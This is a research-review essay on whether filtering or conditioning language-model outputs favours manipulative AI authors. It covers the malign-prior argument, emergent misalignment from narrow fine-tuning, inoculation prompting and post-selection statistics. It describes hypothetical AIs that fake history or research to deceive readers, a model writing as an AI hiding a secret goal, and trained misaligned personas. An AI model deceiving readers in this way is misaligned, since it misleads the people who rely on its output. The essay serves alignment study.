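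In the notation used here, the two sides disagreed about whether nc is larger than (1 − n)m. Invented numbers show how much the answer can vary. Suppose humanity has a 1-in-1,000 chance of banning research on machine learning, and the ban has a 90% chance of surviving each later century. The chance of a ban that lasts two thousand years is then about 1 in 8,000. If the model assigns a prior of one in a million to a manipulative AI that would stage such a ban, the ban is about 120 times as likely to come from people doing something odd as from the AI. If the prior is one in a thousand, the AI is about eight times as likely to be the source. Neither side estimated the prior, and the dispute can't be settled without an estimate.

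Hubinger and colleagues give a reason why c may be higher than it looks. The world a model predicts can differ from ours in ways the prompt doesn't mention. When prompted for a solution to alignment today, a model might predict text from a world where the field has been ahead of ours for decades. If 1% of natural worlds are like that and half of those have a solution, then c is at least 0.5%, even if none of the other 99% have one.

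A higher c makes manipulation less likely, but it doesn't always make the output more useful. Natural worlds can meet an observable condition through mistakes, jokes and fiction as well as real success. Suppose the prior odds of manipulation are 1 to 999, and natural worlds produce a real solution one time in 10,000 but a convincing mistake one time in 100. A text that meets the condition is then a mistake 90% of the time, manipulative 9% and a real solution 0.9%.

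Removing the mistakes would also raise the share of manipulative texts, just as ruling out Confused Alice raised Deceptive Alice's share. Hubinger and colleagues suggest ruling out jokes and fiction by adding observations, such as signed testimonials from researchers or the text still being online on several days. If these observations ruled out every harmless falsehood, but the manipulative AI could fake all the observations, the chance of a real solution would rise from 0.9% to about 9%, and the chance of manipulation from 9% to about 91%.

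### The malign prior

The commenter who feared a staged world referred to an older argument about simplicity. The Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, is an idealised method of prediction. It gives every possible computer program a weight that halves with each additional bit of length. The probability of a sequence of observations is the total weight of the programs that print it. No computer can calculate this prior, but theorists use it as a model of perfect reasoning from evidence.

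In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this prior may be "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument in detail. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. The inhabitants could work out that someone elsewhere is using the Solomonoff prior to make decisions, and that the prior includes the program that simulates their own universe. They could then make that program print accurate predictions for a long time, which keeps its weight high, and print a misleading one when an important decision depends on it.

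Xu estimates that a universe with such inhabitants might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. The observations leading up to an important decision might amount to a million bytes, so specifying the universe would take only a tiny fraction of the bytes needed to explain them. The inhabitants could also concentrate their efforts. Xu guesses that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion of the universes that a general-purpose predictor has to allow for, and about one decision in a thousand. If these guesses are right, concentrating their efforts would give them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

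Xu's malign prior argument has the same structure as Lucassen and Hubinger's. In both, a manipulator matches the observations on purpose, so the observations can't count against it, while the honest explanation loses probability with each unlikely detail. But Xu's manipulators live in another universe that simulates ours, whereas Lucassen and Hubinger's AI is in the world that the model is predicting. Lucassen and Hubinger explicitly assume that their model can't consider the possibility that aliens are simulating the whole world. Someone who rejects Xu's argument can therefore still accept theirs.

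The reply to that commenter, that a language model bases its predictions on its training data, addresses this argument. Such a model need not favor a short program over a likely event, so there is no longer a reason to give simple alien universes so much weight. The reply doesn't change the probability of a manipulative AI when that probability comes from the data, for instance from what people have written about AI development.

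*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) argues that simplicity is not essential to the problem. In its example, humanity asks a superintelligent predictor whether to fight an alien civilisation or give in to its demands. The predictor reasons that simulations of this moment take few resources to run and that millions of them may exist for every real case. It concludes that it is probably in one, works out what the simulators would reward, and advises humanity to give in. The argument only requires a predictor that takes seriously the idea that it is in a simulation. The post acknowledges that the problem probably won't matter in practice for some time.

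Whether a trained language model would reason that way depends on how it represents the source of its data. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a model that treats its data as coming from a particular physical process, such as people collecting text from the internet, from one that considers every process that could have produced the same data. Only the second kind has to account for simulators. They hope that a model won't use capacity on a hypothesis that doesn't improve its predictions in training, but they worry that a very general search for explanations would include it anyway. In that case, the probability of being in a simulation would also limit how unlikely a condition could safely be.

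Another objection concerns foresight. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the inhabitants of a computable universe can't run the Solomonoff prior, because it is uncomputable. They can study practical methods of prediction, but those tend to favour fast programs. A program that simulates an entire universe before it prints anything is extremely slow, so a practical method would give it little weight. The inhabitants would therefore have no predictor that they could both influence and understand well enough to steer. A reply compares them to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess whom the government will trust and exploit that guess without building a copy of the government.

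The reply is right that rough knowledge can be enough to manipulate someone. But rough knowledge also lowers m, which weakens the update. Lucassen and Hubinger's AI has an easier task than Xu's aliens, because its world shares most of our history and contains people very much like those who will write the prompts.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) is by a former sceptic who now thinks the argument isn't obviously flawed. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that a computer is running it, so there must be some explanation for why its observations come from inside a predictor, and simulators who care about predictors would be one. According to the post, these simulators would need a simple universe that produces intelligent life fairly early, a great deal of computing power, and a strong desire to influence other universes. They may also have to coordinate with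 rivals. The post's guess is that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. The malign prior argument therefore shows that a manipulator can in principle exploit a predictor by matching its observations, but it gives little reason to set 1 − n high for a language model.

### Friendly AIs

The calculations so far assume that every AI that arranges events is hostile. Lucassen and Hubinger ask whether friendly AIs would try to reach readers in the same way, but don't answer the question. If they did, the risk would no longer approach 100% as conditions became less likely. Suppose hostile AIs, friendly AIs and natural sources have prior weights of 1, 1 and 998, and that both kinds of AI always meet the condition. If a natural source meets it one time in 10,000, the output comes from a hostile AI about 48% of the time, compared with 91% in the earlier table. Even if natural sources met the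 condition far less often, the risk would stay just below 50%, because selection doesn't change the odds between hostile and friendly AIs when both always meet the condition.

Friendly AIs may not meet the condition so reliably, because an AI that cares about honesty might refuse to fake a thousand years of human history. If it met the condition only a tenth of the time, the risk in this example would rise to 83%. How often it does so also depends on the condition's wording. If the condition requires only a solution to alignment, a friendly AI could meet it by openly writing one. If the condition also requires that humans did the work without any help from AI, only a lying AI can meet it by doing the work itself.

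Hubinger and colleagues consider making friendly AIs more likely by prompting a model with a description of a world whose laboratories use safer methods. The prompt might include news reports that a certain technique produces aligned AI. If the model assigns the technique some chance of working, the reports raise that chance. But if it assigns no chance, the reports instead make it more probable that they are mistaken or manipulative. The user would therefore need a fairly good idea of how to build an aligned AI to write an effective prompt.

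### "Only safe if we were already going to be safe"

Hubinger and colleagues raise a more general difficulty. Having a model predict the real future is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to appear in it, but if they are likely to appear, a good model will predict them and its output will be dangerous to read. The method therefore seems to work only when it isn't needed. They conclude that conditioning predictive models does nothing to lower the overall risk from AI unless somebody finds a way around this problem.

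This is correct for someone who asks about the whole period of danger. A shorter request can still help, because it brings research forward without predicting the most dangerous years. For example, Lucassen and Hubinger suppose, for another purpose, that the alignment problem will take 35 years to solve on average and that very capable AI will arrive in 25, with a standard deviation of five years for each. If the two dates are independent and normally distributed, the solution arrives first only about 8% of the time.

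If a model can supply research that shortens the work by five years, the chance of finishing in time rises to 24%. In the same forecast, the chance that very capable AI arrives within the next five years is only about 1 in 30,000, so predicting those years adds almost no risk beyond the prior chance that a hostile AI already exists. Even if reading the research carried a 10% risk of disaster, the overall chance of success would be about 22%. The research would be worth asking the model for at any risk below 67%.

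The advantage of a short prediction depends on when very capable AI is expected to arrive. If it might arrive next year, even a short prediction has a good chance of including it, and the difficulty that Hubinger and colleagues describe returns in full. The user also can't repeat the method by telling the model that the five years of research already exist and asking for five more, because a hidden AI would explain research that appears overnight.

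## Whether language models infer hidden causes from what they are given

A filter changes the odds of different hidden causes by keeping some outputs and discarding others, whatever happens inside the model. A demanding prompt, by contrast, can make a manipulative author more likely only if the model, in effect, infers which authors could have met the demand and then writes as they would. Whether models do this is an empirical question, and most of the useful evidence that they do dates from 2025 and 2026.

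### Early samples from GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse. When they added "This article was written by" to the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". They concluded that, by the end of the text, the model probably assigned most of its probability to an AI author.

They then moved the author line to the top, under the title, and the model gave the author as "Sophia" instead. The article may therefore have served as evidence about its author. But an author line at the end may also be more common in machine-written articles, regardless of their content. OpenAI had fine-tuned this version to follow instructions, which could have made it more likely to call itself an AI. The sample was also hard to reproduce, because the same prompt later produced a different text, even with the model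 set to always choose the most probable token. And the article was about AI and of ordinary quality, so the sample can't show that better writing points to a different author.

Another test in the same work varied the dates on newspaper excerpts. The model often judged an excerpt inauthentic when it was dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date. It seems to have inferred the text's origin from the date, but it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. A model that infers causes this unevenly might fail to account for a manipulative author that the evidence favours, or produce one that the evidence doesn't support.

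### Asking for a high return

Models that choose actions provide clearer evidence. A decision transformer learns from records of past play, each labelled with its return, the total reward the player received. When the user asks for a high return, the model predicts the action that players usually took before getting one. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) explained in *You Can't Count on Luck* why this goes wrong in games of chance.

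Their simplest example has three actions, which appear equally often in the records. One is safe and always pays 1. One is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so its other outcomes must average −6. The third is a worse gamble that never pays exactly 1. If the user asks for a return of 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(gamble | return of 1) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

The model therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1, or about −0.17. More data would not help, because a third of the players who received 1 did gamble, and the records leave out everyone who gambled and lost.

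In experiments by Paster and colleagues, a decision transformer averaged −0.02 at best on this game, although it could have got 1 for certain. It reached 0.80 on Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random and 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum was again 1. Grouping the records by how the player behaved and asking for a high average return across a group raised the three scores to 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81. Paster and colleagues also proved that such a model can reliably deliver a requested outcome only if conditioning on that outcome doesn't change the odds of the environment's random events.

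A more demanding request can make the choice worse. Suppose we add a lottery that pays 100 once in a thousand tries and otherwise loses 10. Only the lottery can return 100, so a model asked for 100 always plays it and loses 9.89 on average.

These results show that a sequence model can learn to associate a good outcome with the hidden luck behind it. They are less worrying when the model is used to produce a text, because a correct proof is still correct if its author found it by luck, while an agent that copies a lucky gambler's action doesn't get the gambler's luck. The decision transformer's training data also included every relevant cause, with the outcomes labelled. A language model has no records of superhuman AIs faking research, so it would have to construct that cause from what people have written about AI.

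### Narrow training that changes the whole character

In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes, without being asked to and without warning the user. The model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

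Marks and colleagues explain this as an inference about character. In their persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would give that reply to that request. Somebody who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious than a typical helpful assistant is, and malicious people also give bad medical advice. Training on the code therefore makes a malicious character more likely in every context.

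The inferred cause can also be harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the assistant used 19th-century names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. In its answers, the United States had 38 states and the electrical telegraph was a major recent invention.

Betley and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation. A modern assistant would hardly ever give only archaic bird names, so the data fits a 19th-century speaker far better. But it fits equally well a speaker who is modern except when naming birds, so the choice between these two depends on the prior. The prior favors the 19th-century speaker because the model's original training data includes text by many 19th-century writers and presumably none by anyone who writes like one only when asked about birds. The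 explanation is plausible, but Betley and colleagues came up with it after seeing the results, and they say they have no general theory for predicting which broad change a narrow dataset will cause.

In another of their experiments, the training data consisted of 90 facts matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. Each was harmless and none identified him, so checking the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong. The fine-tuned model still took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. If each answer were only twice as likely from Hitler as from an ordinary assistant, 90 independent answers would provide 90 bits of evidence, enough to multiply the odds that they came from Hitler by about 10²⁷.

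### Supplying an innocent explanation

If the model is inferring character from the bad code, an innocent reason for the code should weaken that inference. Statisticians call this explaining away. Suppose one assistant in a hundred is malicious. A malicious assistant writes insecure code half the time without being asked, and an honest one does so by mistake one time in a hundred. One insecure answer has an update factor of 50 and raises the chance of malice from 1% to 34%. A second independent one raises it to 96%. But suppose the user asks for insecure code to use in a security course, and both kinds of assistant comply 90% of the time. The update factor is then one, and even 6,000 insecure answers leave the chance of malice at 1%.

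The original experiment included this control. When users in the training data asked for the insecure code for teaching purposes, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, although the code was almost the same.

Two groups developed the idea into a method. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for testing. This sharply reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task). The models still learned the narrow behaviour they were trained on.

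Their third dataset consisted of harmless answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it also caused some broad misalignment, which the same instruction reduced. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow picks up malice from these answers. If so, models can shift towards a bad character on very poor evidence, and an output that is merely unusual could cause the shift.

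The content of the instruction mattered. An instruction saying that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similar one that mentioned writing code but not the error did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure examples containing a trigger phrase with 6,000 secure examples that lacked it. An instruction to be evil did little, whereas an instruction to be evil only when an unusual token appeared was effective. Explaining away predicts this result, since an assistant that is always evil would not have written the secure examples.

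They also tried to create an explanation from scratch. They first trained a small model to write in capital letters when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When "You are Bob" preceded these answers, the model learned to use capitals but mostly not Spanish, as if Bob's name had accounted for the Spanish. "You are Alice" did less to stop the model learning capitals, and nobody has identified why.

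*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each candidate instruction produced the bad behaviour before training, and compared this with how well the instruction protected the model during training. The two should correlate, because behaviour that an instruction already makes probable is little evidence about the model's character. The correlations were 0.57 for reward hacking, 0.57 for agreeing with users' wrong answers, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

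There were exceptions. One model never hacked its tests under any of the instructions, yet the instructions still protected it. An instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when the researchers replaced "behave" with "respond", though its meaning hardly changed. Wichers and colleagues therefore call the method potentially brittle.

### Inference or a side effect of training

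These results also fit an explanation that involves no reasoning about authors. Training changes a model more when an example is surprising. An instruction that makes bad code less surprising leaves less to learn, so less can spread to other topics. Tan and colleagues favour this account, which overlaps with the Bayesian one because surprising evidence also causes larger updates under Bayes' rule. The two accounts differ on why the change spreads. In the Bayesian account, one underlying character explains behaviour on many topics. The spread could instead be a by-product of training, if the parts of the network that produce bad code also affect other answers.

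Nadaf tested this on a 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5. Before any bad training, the model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker introduced as reckless and once as careful. The differences in its internal activity gave a small set of directions representing the kind of speaker. The directions for four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine, overlapped far more than expected by chance.

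Blocking these directions during training on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero. Blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without training it on bad advice, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is good evidence that the model already had a general representation of bad speakers and that narrow training uses it. But the model with these directions blocked also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, so the intervention may have removed its ability to portray any bad character.

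Nadaf's comparison of insecure code with the educational version was much less clear. At the first training step, the plain version moved the model further towards misaligned answers in 69% of 75 groups of test prompts, as the inference account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the movement the two versions shared, and a step on harmless chat pointed more strongly in the same direction. After 375 steps, models trained on the plain version gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The original result therefore did not appear in this smaller model, and may have reversed.

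Other work supports a role for existing characters. According to Marks and colleagues, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strengthens or suppresses the misalignment and also becomes active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before bad training to predict its scores on individual questions afterward. This suggests that the prior matters as well as the new data.

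In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features of this kind in aligned models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Training on human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same content did. One possible reason is that a nasty document is evidence about its own author, while a nasty answer given as the assistant is evidence about the assistant. This is only a guess, because the two sets also differed in format and in who wrote the sentences.

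The new character may not be coherent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the character will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages the language model's ability to portray distinct characters. In that case, part of the change would come from a loss of skill rather than an inference.

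*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) presents the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the Bayesian account. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the educational code was still misaligned when a test question resembled the training prompts. After inoculation, instructions similar in form to the training instruction could also bring out the misalignment, even if they meant the opposite. If the model had simply explained the bad code away, it would have had no bad character for these prompts to bring out.

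Mixing in good data had a similar effect. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. The rate was 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers formatted as Python code. Another model learned from recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and none when the trip was a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models learn different characters for different contexts. A predictor could reasonably do that, but the triggers in these experiments look more like surface associations than reasons to infer a different character.

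### When good work is the evidence

In most of these experiments, the evidence for a bad character was bad behaviour or a set of biographical clues. The argument about manipulative sources instead requires that a model infer a bad author because the requested work is too good for an honest one.

An experiment by Betley and colleagues gives partial evidence that language models infer hidden causes. They trained a model on benevolent goals that matched those of the reprogrammed machine in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the earlier machine, which the same actor plays. The model had inferred a character from its good behaviour, including a bad side that the training data never showed. But the clues pointed to one famous character, and the model did not have to notice that the behaviour was too good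 to be true.

Models can also draw on fiction to fill in a hidden motive. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model supplied paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover, and then wrote a reply that hid the goal. Because the prompt had already stated that a secret goal existed, the test shows that a model can produce a deceptive AI character, but not that a request for excellent research makes one more likely.

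In *What is Good?* (2026), a language model judged prose from six tiers of quality, and the researchers read its 30 written chains of reasoning. The model named the author or work in six of them, all for passages in the top two tiers. It was therefore more likely to name a source for better prose, but it did so by recognising famous passages, not by working out who could have written an unfamiliar one. Recognition doesn't seem to explain all of its scores, because deliberately damaged versions of the passages scored lower.

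The comparison between strong chess games in 1990 and 2022 was only a thought experiment, but it suggests a more direct test. Researchers could show a model unfamiliar games of increasing strength with different dates, and measure the probability it assigns to a human or a machine author. They could then do the same with research, keeping the topic and style fixed while making the result less and less likely to have come from human researchers. If the probability of an AI author rose, they would still need to test whether the model treated that AI as honest. None of the experiments described here does this, so they don't show that a model asked for excellent work infers an author who manipulates the world.

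Another, more ordinary explanation for a prompt that describes an astonishing result is that somebody made it up to see what the model would write. Hubinger and colleagues count this as a practical problem, because a model that reaches this conclusion may only continue the prompt. The same conclusion would also limit the danger from a manipulative AI. A person inventing a prompt can meet any condition, just as a manipulative AI can, so more demanding conditions don't favour the AI over the person. If the model's prior were one in a thousand for an invented prompt and one in a million for a manipulative AI, the invented prompt would remain a thousand times as likely as the AI, however improbable the result.

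### Models that do more than predict

This problem is stronger in chatbots because their developers train them to treat a user's message as a request. "Write a complete solution to the alignment problem" contains no claim that a solution exists, so there is no unlikely event whose cause the model could infer. Its reply depends mainly on how the assistant would handle the request.

Developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a high score. The resulting distribution may not match the original one under any condition. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that fine-tuning conditions a model on each training example as evidence, and find it somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text in which a user was about to toss a coin, where heads meant a harmless probability puzzle and tails meant a program for poisoning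 a city's water. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model from which Anthropic developed it usually gave the two results about equal probability.

A pure predictor should not favour the pleasanter task when predicting a fair coin toss. The later training had affected predictions even in the user's part of the conversation. Marks and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. Whatever the reason, a user who asks such a model for a forecast may get one shaped by the assistant's preferences.

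*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* examines which motivations would lead a model to behave in ways that training rewards. A model might want a high score, or it might want something else and seek a high score to keep its influence. It might also have a set of habits that together score well. The patterns learned from human text act as a prior over these possibilities. According to the post, that prior should matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning.

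On this view, selection would still be unsafe if the predictor picture failed, because the suspected source of manipulation would then be the model's own motivations rather than the world described in the prompt. A model that wanted to pass a test could do so without inferring anything about other worlds. How fast models are moving away from prediction is uncertain. Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the persona selection model had not seemed to become a weaker guide during 2025, even though developers greatly increased this kind of training that year.

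## What a selected output is evidence of

Keeping the best of a thousand outputs affects a user's judgement of both how good that output really is and what kind of source wrote it. The same problem arises in research, where people look at many results and publish the interesting ones. Statisticians use the term "post-selection inference" for methods that stay valid when the same data are used to choose what to report and to draw conclusions about it.

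### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a thousand outputs are equally good and a test scores each one with some random error. The output with the luckiest error comes first, so the winning score is too high, an effect called the winner's curse. *Sampling models for selective inference* (García Rasines and Young, 2025) gives the example of a clinical trial that tests many treatments and takes only the most promising ones further. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the largest ones tend to overstate the true effects.

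*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies the winner's curse on leaderboards that rank language models. In one example, two models with long-run success rates of 50% and 50.5% each take a test of 500 tasks. By the usual normal approximation, the better model wins only slightly more than half the time, and the winner's score is on average about 1.2 percentage points too high, more than twice the real gap. If the better model's rate is 60% instead, it nearly always wins and the bias almost disappears. Correcting the scores reduces the inflation, but nearly equal models remain hard to rank.

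Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on the bias:

|bias| ≤ σ√(2I)

Here σ is the size of the random error in each score, and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the scores and the choice. It measures how much one reveals about the other, so it is zero if the user chooses without looking at the scores. If a thousand outputs are equally good and the user takes the one with the highest score, the scores determine the choice, and each output is equally likely to be chosen. I is then ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, and the limit is 3.7σ. For independent, normally distributed errors, the actual bias is about 3.2σ.

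A user who picks at random from the top ten reduces the bias. The information falls to ln(1,000/10), or 4.61 nats, which lowers the limit to 3.0σ and the true bias to about 2.6σ. Real differences in quality also reduce it, because luck then has less influence on the choice.

The 6.91 nats equal 9.97 bits, which matches the selection bits of a filter that passes one output in a thousand. In other cases the two quantities can differ greatly. Russo and Zou consider researchers who measure many biological markers, choose the one that varies most between patients and report its average. If the data are normally distributed, the sample average is independent of the sample variance, so even very strict selection causes no bias. Similarly, choosing the shortest of a thousand outputs would not inflate its score if length were unrelated to the errors. It could still change the odds of a manipulative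 source if such a source tended to write shorter texts.

The limit covers only random errors. An output that fools the test every time gets the same high score each time, so its score is unbiased in this sense but still a poor measure of its quality.

### Correcting for the selection

*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) shows how selection raises the error rate of an ordinary significance test. Its principle is that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In the paper's example, scientists measure many effects, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those that measure more than 1 in either direction. The usual test counts a measurement beyond 1.96 in either direction as a discovery, which happens 5% of the time when there is no real effect. But only 32% of measurements of non-existent effects are tested, so the error rate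 among those is 5/32, or about 16%. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 brings it back to 5%.

The general method replaces the probability of the data with their probability given that selection took place. If y is the data and θ is the unknown quantity,

P(y | θ, selected) = P(y | θ) × P(selected | y) / P(selected | θ)

With a sharp cutoff, P(selected | y) is one for outputs above the cutoff and zero for those below it. The formula then removes the part of the original distribution below the cutoff and rescales the rest, which gives a truncated likelihood.

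For example, suppose a laboratory reports an estimate of an effect θ, with a standard error of 1, only if the estimate exceeds 2. If the reported estimate is 4, the value of θ that makes it most probable is 3.9, so the correction for selection hardly matters. That value drops to 2.5 for an estimate of 3, and to −7.8 for an estimate of 2.1, because estimates that only just pass are typical of effects far below the cutoff. But an effect of zero makes the estimate of 2.1 about half as probable as −7.8 does, so the evidence for such an extreme value is weak, and an estimate this close to the cutoff reveals very little about θ.

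Sarfati and Vilfort (2026), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, propose this kind of correction for results that economists add to a study after seeing the data. They applied it to an experiment on sleep among the urban poor, using three plausible accounts of why the researchers had reported an extra result. Depending on the account, the correction ranged from zero to an economically meaningful amount. No correction is needed if the reason for adding a result was unrelated to the data, such as the arrival of a new statistical method.

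More complicated selection rules involve more geometry. The lasso is a regression method that keeps a few predictors and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero. Jason Lee and co-authors worked out which data sets lead the lasso to keep the same predictors. These data sets form regions with flat sides, so the truncated distributions are fairly easy to calculate. According to *Integrative Methods for Post-Selection Inference Under Convex Constraints* (2016), their work made exact inference feasible after many popular ways of choosing variables, provided the errors are normal.

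A simpler remedy is to select with one part of the data and draw conclusions from the rest. Geneticists often search for promising genes in one group of people and confirm them in another. Similarly, a user can run a new, independent test on the winning output, and that test's score is free of the winner's curse. Fithian and colleagues object that splitting wastes information, because the data used for selection contains information beyond the selection itself.

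Reusing a test is sometimes less harmful than it sounds. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) considers developers who compare a new language model with the current one on the test items they used to select the current one. Luck has probably raised the current model's score on those items, so a new model has to beat an inflated score to win.

By design, none of these corrections uses the fact that the result passed as evidence. Fithian and colleagues don't count passing as evidence for a real effect, even if it would be extremely surprising without one. But someone worried about a manipulative source wants to know what passing is evidence of.

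### Whether a Bayesian needs a correction

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid argued that Bayesian conclusions need no correction for selection, because Bayes' rule already uses all the data and the decision to look at the largest result adds nothing to them. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid's*, illustrated this with simulated drugs. Their true effects came from a known distribution, and the measurement errors had four times the variance of the effects, so the best estimate of a drug's true effect was a fifth of its measured effect. This held for the best drug in a group of ten as well as for one picked at random.

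Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, added a case in which a Bayesian does have to correct for selection. Somebody takes 200 measurements of a single drug, splits them at random into ten groups of 20 and reports only the highest average. The Bayesian must correct for this because all ten averages concern the same drug.

Yekutieli (2008) explains the difference with an example in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*. Students' abilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, an exam measures ability with an error of the same variance, and a college admits everyone who scores above 0. If an admitted student scored 1, a professor should predict an ability of 0.5, with no correction for selection. Yekutieli also considers a rule that amounts to letting every student resit the exam until they score above 0 and recording only the last score. Under that rule,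 a score of 1 predicts an ability of 0.10.

When the parameter θ is drawn afresh with the data, as when each student takes the exam once, the posterior is

P(θ | y, selected) ∝ P(θ) × P(y | θ)

When θ stays fixed while the data are redrawn, as when students resit, it is

P(θ | y, selected) ∝ P(θ) × P(y | θ) / P(selected | θ)

If everyone takes the exam once, able students pass more often and so make up a larger share of those admitted. This raises the probability that an admitted student is able by exactly as much as the correction for selection would lower it. If everyone can resit until they pass, everyone is eventually admitted, so admission is no evidence of ability. Dawid's argument therefore holds only when parameters are drawn afresh, as in the first case, and not when they are fixed.

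Even for parameters drawn afresh, the prior has to be roughly right. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 small effects and selected the 932 most striking measurements. With the correct prior, 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected effects. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, the intervals contained it for 95.1% of all effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones. In a comment on Senn's article, Dawid wrote that selection can greatly increase how much the choice of prior matters, and that routine priors may then lead to conclusions nobody should believe.

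Part of the dispute is about what counts as data. Simonsohn (2014), in *Posterior-Hacking*, simulated researchers who analyse one experiment in several ways and report whatever works. When there was no real effect, they obtained a p-value below 0.01 in 20.1% of cases and a Bayes factor above 3, a Bayesian standard of similar strictness, in 20.8%. Hitzig and Stegenga (2020), in *The Problem of New Evidence*, argue that the evidence should include the search that produced the result. In one example, a scientist testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks finds no effect in the whole group, in either sex or in either age group, and then finds that it seems to protect young men. A Bayesian who knows about the earlier failures can take them into account.

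### Causes that vary between outputs and causes that don't

The same distinction applies to the hidden causes of a model's outputs. A per-sample cause is drawn afresh with each output, like the ability of a new student. The character the model happens to write as could be one. A shared cause, such as a disposition the model acquired in training, is the same for every output, like the ability of a student who keeps resitting.

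Suppose a natural source passes a test 1% of the time and a manipulative source passes it 50% of the time. If the source is a per-sample cause and one output in a thousand is manipulative, then the manipulative share of accepted outputs is

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 4.8%

The update factor is 50. It doesn't matter how many outputs failed first, because each failed output had its own source.

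Correcting for selection, as statisticians usually do out of caution, would be a mistake here because it would lead the user to underestimate the danger, even though it keeps scientists from exaggerating their discoveries. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, point out that it can be unclear whether a parameter is fixed or drawn afresh, and they recommend making the correction to avoid any bias. They explain that the correction works like a prior that gives more weight to values that seldom pass. In the example above, it would favour the natural source by a factor of 50. If passing outputs from the two sources look alike, the corrected probability of manipulation is 0.1%, while the true share is 4.8%.

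If the source is a shared cause, the fact that "we sampled until one passed" is not evidence by itself. Either source would eventually produce an output that passes, so the update factor is one. An event that is certain to happen has zero selection bits, so it can't change the probability of any cause. But this doesn't make the accepted output safe. If the chance of a manipulative disposition was 10% before sampling, it is still 10% afterward, and if the disposition is manipulative, every output came from the manipulative source.

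Mandel and Rinott (2007), in *On statistical inference under selection bias*, show how much the distinction can matter. A scientist runs experiments of 20 trials each and visits a statistician only after one yields at most one success. The statistician doesn't know how many earlier experiments the scientist didn't report. Suppose the scientist reports no successes, and all success rates were equally likely beforehand. If each experiment has its own success rate, there is a 95% chance that this one's rate lies between 0.1% and 16%. If all the experiments share one rate, the range is 0.3% to 70%, because the scientist would eventually have had a poor enough result to report even if the rate was high.

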